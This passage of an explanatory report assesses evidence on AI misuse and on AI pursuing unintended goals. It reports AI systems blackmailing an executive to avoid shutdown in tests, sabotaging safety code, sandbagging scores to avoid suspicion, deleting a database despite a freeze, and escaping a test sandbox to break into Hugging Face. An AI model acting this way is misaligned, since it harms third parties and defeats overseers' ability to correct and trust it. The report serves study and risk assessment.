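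Fraudsters can avoid this problem by finding people who already want to talk. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of over 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages, or nearly 100 per person. Users paid to keep the conversations going. The company also hired real people to make video calls, which Claude couldn't do.

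In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. No published experiment shows how much more the company earned than it would have with human staff. But the conditions resembled those in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI so persuasive, because each person talked directly with the system.

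### Changes to the attack model

In the attack model, the number of attempts per attacker has changed most clearly so far. One activist targeted 42 organisations, and one gang attacked about 30 companies in four days.

The modest rise in exploited flaws doesn't contradict this, because VulnCheck counts a flaw once, whether attackers use it against one victim or ten thousand. Many of the attackers Anthropic caught got in with stolen passwords, which VulnCheck's count doesn't include. A count of victims would be a better measure, but neither company provides one.

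There is less evidence that AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed. The records of cyberattacks have no control group. In biology, the invented example assumed that AI made success five times as likely. That is a much larger gain than novices achieved with mid-2025 models. It is also larger than the gain experts got in the written tests, although those tests measured the quality of plans, not the success of attacks.

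Nobody has measured whether AI makes more people willing to attack. Anthropic judges that AI has cut the cost of attacks while leaving the possible gains about the same, so attackers can now target victims who were once not worth the effort. That means more attacks, each about as damaging as before. They do real harm, but are not direct evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe.

There is clearer evidence that AI can reduce the need for accomplices. A weapons group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software, with one copy writing the code and another reviewing it. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

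Governments have used AI to reduce the staff they need for surveillance. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a Chinese unit monitoring religious affairs that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month.

In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The system bypassed a legal requirement that phone companies hand over certain records only with a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the system kept working because it ran on models installed on local computers.

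## How do AI systems come to pursue goals nobody intended?

An AI system can end up with a harmful goal that nobody chose, unlike in cases of misuse, where a person supplies the goal. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied control and communication in machines and living things, described this danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared it to the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. He also imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximised output. The owner might go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he couldn't sell, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games might sacrifice the country to win on points.

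Wiener advised anyone using a machine that is hard to interrupt to check first that its purpose is one "which we really desire". He thought a machine could be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if it wasn't more intelligent, because they might realize too late that they should turn it off. He also argued that, contrary to popular belief, machines can produce more than people put into them. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training.

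### The wrong objective

The makeshift radio that Krakovna cited came from an attempt to build an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe how Layzell connected ten transistors to a board of programmable switches and let a genetic algorithm choose the wiring. He wanted the circuit to oscillate 25,000 times a second. But randomly wired transistors almost never oscillate, so at first the algorithm had no oscillating circuits to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

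Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The signals stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second that each measurement lasted, which was enough to earn a good score.

This is specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as written while defeating its purpose. Researchers call it reward hacking when it happens in training by reward. Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio because they were studying how new senses evolve, and the circuit had in effect evolved one. It was useless to anyone who needed an oscillator. The score measured only the output, so a circuit that picked up a signal could score as well as one that generated it.

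AI systems can fool human judges in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing the judges that answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

A system with an incomplete objective can harm what the objective leaves out, not just neglect it. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. As he puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* cautions that these side effects are likely when the system drives something to an unusually high or low level, but less clear when an ordinary level is enough.

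Suppose the security firm's agent can divide up to 10 units of effort between speed and care, and the true value of its work to the hospital is ln(speed) + ln(care). Because ln is the natural logarithm, each extra unit of speed or care adds less value than the one before, and value falls without limit as either approaches zero. The firm scores the agent on speed alone.

| Speed | Care | Score | True value |
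|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | about 0 |

At the start, six of the ten units are idle, so the agent can become faster without becoming less careful. Once it is using all ten, it can only get faster by becoming less careful. The score keeps rising, but the hospital's gains shrink, and once speed passes about 9.6 the hospital is worse off than at the start. Raising speed from 9.9 to 9.99 would add less than 1% to the score and cut the true value to −2.30. The hospital would benefit at first, which might persuade the firm to leave the agent running.

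Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The robot keeps improving its score on that objective for as long as it can. Under certain conditions, the person's losses eventually exceed any limit, whatever method the robot uses.

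The features must compete for limited resources, so that the robot can't keep raising one forever without lowering another. Large enough changes in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable, which can happen when each feature brings diminishing returns. At least one feature missing from the objective must be able to fall low enough to do serious harm, and the objective must stay the same.

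These conditions matter. If the hospital's contract required at least one unit of care, the outcome could be no worse than the third row of the table, which is still better than the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person who keeps updating the objective can keep gaining, if the robot doesn't waste resources. But the robot must not interfere with the updates or change the world too quickly for people to react, which was Wiener's worry.

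Companies revise their objectives, so the theorem's worst case is unlikely to occur in full. But they can't easily add something they don't know how to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends videos or posts. It can easily count clicks but has no good measure of its users' well-being. They say this kind of mismatch already contributes to clickbait, misinformation and addiction online.

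Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to stories like Russell's because designers needn't write the goal as a simple formula, a point that also weakens Krakovna's example of the self-driving car. In one of Russell's stories, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this. It refused, saying that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

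The answer is good evidence that a language model can fill in what an instruction leaves out, but weaker evidence of how a model would act in the middle of a long task, when a harmful step would help it succeed. Developers still have to choose a score for training, and the model's ability to interpret instructions doesn't correct errors in that score.

### The right objective and the wrong lesson

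A system can learn the wrong goal even if it is scored on exactly what its designers want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

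In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and going right was probably easier to learn. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco and colleagues think two conditions are necessary. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that transfer to new situations, and there must be a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Most real problems meet both conditions, but a system won't necessarily learn the substitute.

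Sometimes even a person couldn't tell from the training which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, but nothing in the training showed whether to look for the colour or the shape. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that acts incompetently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner even though it could observe the penalties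 it was receiving, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives further evidence that these failures are not just incompetence. It describes simulated mice that failed to find cheese in a maze but could still reach the corner where the cheese had usually been, although training never rewarded them for going to the corner itself.

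Language models can make the same kind of error. Shah and colleagues gave a model ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. When they then asked the model for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned to always ask a question before answering.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a language model on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every answer in the training data was right, but the model learned to choose the letter A instead of the correct answer. Its written reasoning could support the correct option while it selected A, the letter that training had rewarded.

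In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, but keys were scarce in training and it learned to seek them too. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. Thorstad also argues that modern language models are unlikely to do this, since any of them can explain why it would be a mistake. The experiment with the letter A shows that a model can work out the right answer and still choose another. But the researchers set out to produce this failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

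A similar ambiguity affects AI systems that check other work. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI trained to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label in its training data is right, the AI may learn to predict what a human engineer would say about the code instead of whether the code works. Both goals lead to the same answers until the engineer makes a mistake, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

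More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agent became much more likely to go after it. But it is hard to know in advance what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a woman's meetings with friends. It keeps booking them during the pandemic because a restaurant table was what she wanted in every training example.

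Thorstad expects this problem to shrink as developers train systems on a wider range of situations, and he notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But they do show that it can occur even when the feedback is correct.

### Why most goals might favour power

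Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that systems with almost any goal would have reason to pursue instrumental goals, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom called such aims convergent because reaching them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different goals, and he concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

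Even if nothing goes wrong in training, a harmless goal such as fetching coffee could lead to the same behaviour as a harmful one, unless the system also has a goal that restrains it.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and proves that, in certain settings, more goals favour a choice that keeps more options open than one that keeps fewer. Suppose being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a system choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it prefers, so staying on is the better choice for nine goals out of ten.

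The proofs rest on strong assumptions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that earlier proofs assume a particular kind of environment and a particular kind of goal, in which the agent adds up rewards over time. His own version is more general, but it still assumes an agent that always picks whatever best serves its goal on average, and it represents our ignorance of that goal by treating it as random. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so a developer who knows something about what a system learned can improve on the nine-in-ten figure.

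Tarsney concludes that the argument contains some truth but may not predict much, because many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. A law degree and a medical degree each lead to careers that the other doesn't, so someone who knew nothing about a student's aims couldn't say which she should choose. Prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The formal argument is therefore weakest for AI systems near human ability that have little chance of gaining so much power, and these are the systems that matter most if there is no singularity.

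Thorstad thinks people move too quickly between three claims. Power might help with most goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents will seek it, or that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. He says money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

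The comparison is reassuring only if AI systems have similar scruples, strong enough to restrain them. An agent whose only goal was speed would have none. A language model trained on human writing may have some, but training could still weaken them or leave gaps. Thorstad is right that usefulness alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe would follow, but a system missing one scruple could still do serious harm on a smaller scale.

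A wrong goal would be hardest to detect in a system that understood its own situation. Shah and colleagues describe one that knows its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves, so it behaves well throughout training and earns the same score as a system with the right goal. In one of their stories, an AI that writes code has learned the goal of getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts its code. It writes good code until it can steal money and bribe people to click instead. They call the story quite implausible as written but know of no concrete technical reason to rule it out.

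### Could the goals be weak, or close enough?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that future systems will pursue their goals so relentlessly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she distinguishes a system that always does whatever best serves its goal from one that only tends to act in useful ways. An AI that helps run Walmart might plan and forecast like a good manager without looking for strange new ways to raise profits. She adds that if relentless systems tend to cause nasty surprises, customers will prefer less relentless ones.

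Grace admits that the market might still produce systems that are too relentless for society's good, because some of the harm falls on people other than the customer. In one of her scenarios, buyers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, as chatbots and image generators do. Companies have since put great effort into agents that pursue a task through hundreds of steps. These agents may be far from the single-minded machines in the proofs, but a milder system, like the agent that followed the wrong partner, can still cause harm without planning to take over anything.

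Grace also argues that many goals are too short-term to justify seizing power. Someone whose main aim is to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend time raising money for better chess lessons. This is a good reason to doubt that most agents would plan to take over the world. But she notes that people could train systems to have longer-term goals. Even a system whose goal lasts only a weekend could crash a hospital's servers in that time.

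Grace's other main objection is that an AI's values might be close enough to ours. People disagree about values, so a system wouldn't need a perfect copy of anyone's. She compares learning values to learning faces. An AI trained on many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might.

The speed and care example partly supports her. Suppose the firm includes care in the score but gives it too little weight, and the agent gets the highest score it can.

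| Weight on care (correct weight is 1) | Care the agent chooses | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 3.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Halving the weight on care leaves the hospital only slightly worse off. Even with a weight of one-tenth, it does better than its starting value of 1.39. The result is disastrous only when care has almost no weight, so we can infer little about slightly wrong objectives from proofs about objectives that leave something out completely.

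Much therefore depends on the kind of error training produces. The agent that ran past the coin had learned a different goal that happened to fit its training, rather than learning to value the coin slightly too little. Grace recognises a more extreme version of this problem, in which a system pretends to share its trainers' values while its real goal could be almost anything. She also thinks more capable systems probably leave less room for error, and nobody knows how close a system's values must be to the intended ones.

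### How harm grows with skill

The systems in these experiments needed only a goal that differed from the intended one and enough skill to reach it. None of them designed a better version of itself.

More skill can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. Shah and colleagues put a learning agent in a simulated forest, where it earned rewards for cutting down trees, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that cutting faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually destroyed the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where a cleared forest couldn't grow back, the agent still cut down every tree, so learning from the mistake would have come too late.

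Better planning can have the same effect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions and judges which result is best. Improving poor predictions will probably make the agent behave better, but if its judgement is biased, better predictions may only make it more effective at reaching the wrong result. Similarly, a security agent that could reach only nine units of speed would leave the hospital better off than before, while one that could reach 9.9 would wipe out the benefit.

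More capable systems may also be less likely to learn the wrong goal, because they understand instructions better and have usually trained on more varied examples. But expected harm is the chance of a wrong goal multiplied by the damage it would do. If a new model were half as likely to have a wrong goal but could do three times as much damage with it, expected harm would rise by 50%.

The argument about power assumes a more capable system than the other arguments do. A circuit can exploit a badly chosen score with no information about people. To avoid being switched off, a system has to recognise that someone might do it and find a way to prevent it. That takes planning and some knowledge of its own situation, but not the ability to build a better AI. Researchers can test how well current models plan and how much they know about their situation.

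## What do experiments and incidents show about unintended behaviour?

An AI system with the wrong goal may behave well until that goal conflicts with the intended one, so experimenters build situations in which the two conflict. This gives them control over the conditions but makes their results easy to dismiss as staged. Incidents with deployed agents avoid this objection, but they rarely leave enough evidence to show why the agent acted as it did.

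### Blackmail at an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which Anthropic had 16 leading models, its own and its competitors', act as office agents at an invented company. In the best-known test, the model learns from company email that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at five that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

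The researchers varied whether the company was abandoning a goal it had given the model and whether it planned to replace the model. Some models resorted to blackmail when only one of these was true, and the models hardly ever misbehaved when neither was. Direct orders not to endanger people or exploit their private lives reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

The scenario is very artificial. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model few other options and placed the crucial facts side by side, and they knew of no such case in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, compares such research with decades-old attempts to teach apes language. It argues that both fields rely on striking anecdotes, often without a proper control, and describe them in terms borrowed from human psychology.

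A model may also guess that the situation is a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle 55.1% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was a test. This makes it harder to argue that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, though it doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference.

Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write more than 1,000 scenarios that gave models a chance to deceive, cheat or evade oversight. Across 11 open-weight models, they detected risky behaviour in 14% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The rates were far lower for newer generations. Those models may be safer, but Kumarage and colleagues note that they may instead be better at recognising tests.

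Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, call the blackmail scenario "highly contrived", but they still used it in research at Google DeepMind. An experimental version of Gemini, trained only to imitate example answers written by another AI model (the "teacher"), also resorted to blackmail. Removing the examples for certain small sets of prompts did not stop the blackmail, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did.

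The blackmail was therefore largely a habit passed on from one model to another. The argument about instrumental goals suggests that a model would work out for itself that staying switched on helps it reach its goals. This version of Gemini did not have to, so the result is weaker evidence for the argument. It is still not reassuring, because Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the examples passed on the habit.

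### From cheating to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic in November 2025, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers took a model fresh from pre-training and gave it extra documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit early with a signal that normally means its tests have passed. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, which they knew were open to such tricks.

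The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests for quite different kinds of misbehaviour. When the researchers asked it to help with code for a safety project that included a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in agentic tasks.

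MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came less from the cheating than from training the model to do something it had reason to think was forbidden.

Anthropic had made cheating more likely by describing the tricks and choosing tasks on which they worked. Ordinary training might produce less cheating, or milder cheating. Anthropic also did not consider the resulting models dangerous, because their misbehaviour was easy to detect. But nobody had rewarded the sabotage, and the company had really used these tasks, so this set-up is much closer to normal development than the one with the email about Kyle.

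### Siding with the grader

During training, developers use an automatic grader to score a model's output. A model that tries to score well with the grader behaves just like one that tries to help the user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a way to tell the two apart (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

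Telling the model in its prompt that the grader rewards something else doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 recognised it and followed the user. The researchers instead made two copies of each model and trained them on thousands of invented memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other's these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

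The documents have to describe two authorities with opposing preferences. In early trials they described only one authority. A model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. When the documents gave the two authorities opposing preferences, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

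Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 87% means odds of 87 to 13. Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, for their main measure, which concerns coding style. Plain percentages can hide an effect when a model already does something nearly all the time, because there is little room for an increase. In log-odds, the gap in the promise test grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 during training.

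The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning from them that the grader rewards finishing. It may already have assumed that finishing earned the reward. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest.

The same pattern appeared in harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while the balance between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. Training a model to cheat also moved it towards the grader. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

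These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe a product people could use. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one authority for unrelated reasons.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results could be right. Still, the original result comes from one training run at one company, which is not enough to establish a general rule.

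Other companies' models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. It then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A confused model might open the wrong file, but it would have no reason to disguise its score. Højmark and colleagues also report that METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

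### Why the habit might spread

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes a trait spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as trying to please the grader.

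An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a simpler model to show how this could happen. An AI can learn the skills that each kind of task requires, or it can learn to work out what the grader will check. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. With ten kinds of task, the AI gets 1,000 attempts at each. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only ten at each, but it can practise predicting what the grader will check on all 10,000. If that skill carries over from task to task better than the others do, the AI will come to rely on it once training is varied enough.

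More varied training helped to correct the agent that ran past the coin, but it can't break the link between pleasing the grader and earning reward, because the grader gives the reward in every task.

The simple model rests on strong assumptions. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help an AI that is trying to please the grader, which is probably unrealistic, according to the essay. Readers objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, so varied training should favour plenty of harmless skills too. One added that if pleasing the grader requires the ordinary skill anyway, the AI may gain nothing by learning both. Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on real training runs, so their work is better evidence than the essay. But even if we could predict which habits spread, we wouldn't know how much damage they would do, and an AI that tried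 to please a good grader might behave well.

### Deleted files and ignored orders

Agents have also caused damage in ordinary use. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. By his account on X, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives after he had ordered a freeze on changes. It then told him he could not restore the database, but he later did. It had also filled the application with invented people, although he had repeatedly told it not to make up data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

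The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason caused it.

In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's programming agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each file it tried to move then overwrote the previous one.

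In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, let the open-source agent OpenClaw sort her email and told it to ask before acting. It began deleting messages without asking and kept going after she told it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to her computer to stop it. She blamed the size of her inbox, which had made the record of the agent's work too long. The software replaced that record with a summary, which left out her instruction to ask first.

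One way to tell a mistake from an unintended goal is to supply the missing information and run the task again. Gupta's agent would probably have created the folder if it had been told that the folder didn't exist, and OpenClaw would probably have asked Yue first if it had still had her instruction, so both cases look like plain mistakes. The invented people in Lemkin's application are harder to explain as a mistake, because the agent had the instruction and the fake data made the application look more finished than it was. That is closer to specification gaming, though an outsider can't be sure without the full logs.

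All three stories come from people who had something dramatic to tell. They show that such failures happen, but not how often, because people rarely post about an agent that sorted their email correctly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious public case so far came from a test that went beyond its intended limits. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) reports that it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and switched off the filters that normally block it. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through an internal server.

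The models found and exploited an unknown flaw in that server's software, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the solutions to the test. They then broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials, and took the solutions from its live database. They also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services. OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

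Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before it explained the break-in. In that incident, another pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenAI had told the models to find complex ways to break into things, so the attack is less surprising than the choice of target. Like the invented security firm's agent that moved from test copies to a hospital's live servers, the models tried to improve a score by going outside the limits people had set. This fits the pursuit of an unintended goal much better than a mistake, because the models used a lot of computing power to get out and then looked for the answers instead of solving the problems.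 Confusion could still explain part of it, since they may have treated everything they could reach as part of the exercise.

Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, reports that some critics instead see these incidents as evidence of "slapdash and incompetent" security and testing, or even as publicity stunts. The publicity theory fits this case badly, because Hugging Face found the intruder and announced the break-in before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. The complaint about security is fair, since a better-isolated test would probably have prevented the attack, but it would not have changed what the models were trying to do.

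Three outside researchers have also examined the models' behaviour, one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two from METR. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, without payment from the company. They describe a hack lasting several days in which agents coordinated through a shared "message board" that nobody had authorised. Their work mostly covered 7–13 July and left out earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

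### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for this. A system must be able to undermine human control, be inclined to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working independently.

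The experiments mostly test whether models are inclined to act against the wishes of the people in charge. The blackmail tests and the work on graders show that models sometimes do, at least in particular settings, but they show little about whether a model could get away with it. In the blackmail test, for instance, the researchers supplied the email account and an executive with an affair to hide.

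The Hugging Face break-in does more to change estimates of what AI models can do. The models got out of an isolated environment at a leading AI company and into another company's live systems, without anyone planning the route for them. OpenAI also cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that show models such as GPT-5.6 Sol getting better at long, multi-step hacking operations. Loss of control would require these abilities, among others.

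The three conditions are also connected, because a system's opportunities depend on its own skill as well as on the permissions people give it. OpenAI had tried to deny the models the opportunity by cutting off their internet access, but they were capable enough to create it.

Even so, this was not a full loss of control, because the defenders stopped the intrusion and OpenAI could still shut the prototype down. To escape for good, a system would have to keep running somewhere after its developer and victims had found it and were trying to remove it. OpenAI's account doesn't describe the models trying to do this, so the break-in is poor evidence about whether they could. The judgement of February 2026 no longer holds for a temporary escape that harms outsiders, but it probably still holds, by a smaller margin, for a lasting loss of control.

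### Which harm has the better evidence?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) sorts the risks of the most advanced AI into five areas. It finds that three have already caused real harm "to a considerable extent": misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and risks to critical systems. The effects on jobs, education and society are building up gradually. It concludes that people do not yet understand well enough what conditions could set off catastrophic and existential risks.

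This supports the view that misuse is the more immediate problem, but the categories don't match the division between misuse and unintended harm. A critical system can fail because of an attack or because of an agent's mistake. The catastrophic category includes both loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities, which could help a terrorist. The World Internet Conference also leaves out military uses, so its assessment doesn't cover cases like the school in Minab.

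The evidence of actual harm is stronger for misuse than for unintended behaviour. Misuse has had real victims, but there is usually no comparison with what the same criminals would have done without AI.

Researchers often have better evidence of what causes misaligned behaviour than they do for misuse, because they can run the same model hundreds of times and change one belief or one instruction. But most of the victims, like Kyle, are fictional. The Hugging Face break-in had a real victim, and the AI was fairly clearly pursuing a goal nobody intended, but it happened during a test with the usual safeguards off. The known cases from ordinary use mostly involve lost files and email, and several were plain mistakes.

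The difference arises partly because a theft victim has a reason to report it, whereas a company whose agent deletes the wrong files or cheats on a task may fix the problem and tell nobody. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such reports, the small number of public cases is weak evidence that unintended behaviour is rare.

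## How much harm is possible if AI never far exceeds human ability?

An AI agent as skilled as a good human hacker is about as dangerous as one, and the world already copes with many good human hackers. If AI levels off near human ability, the main reason to expect much worse harm is that whoever has one such system can run a great many copies of it.

### Counting the copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems wouldn't need superintelligence to defeat humanity. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He considers only whether AI systems would succeed if they tried this together, not whether they would want to. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person can do when working remotely from a computer, and no more.

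Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has finished training has enough hardware to run many copies:

copies running for a year = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second to run one copy × seconds in a year)

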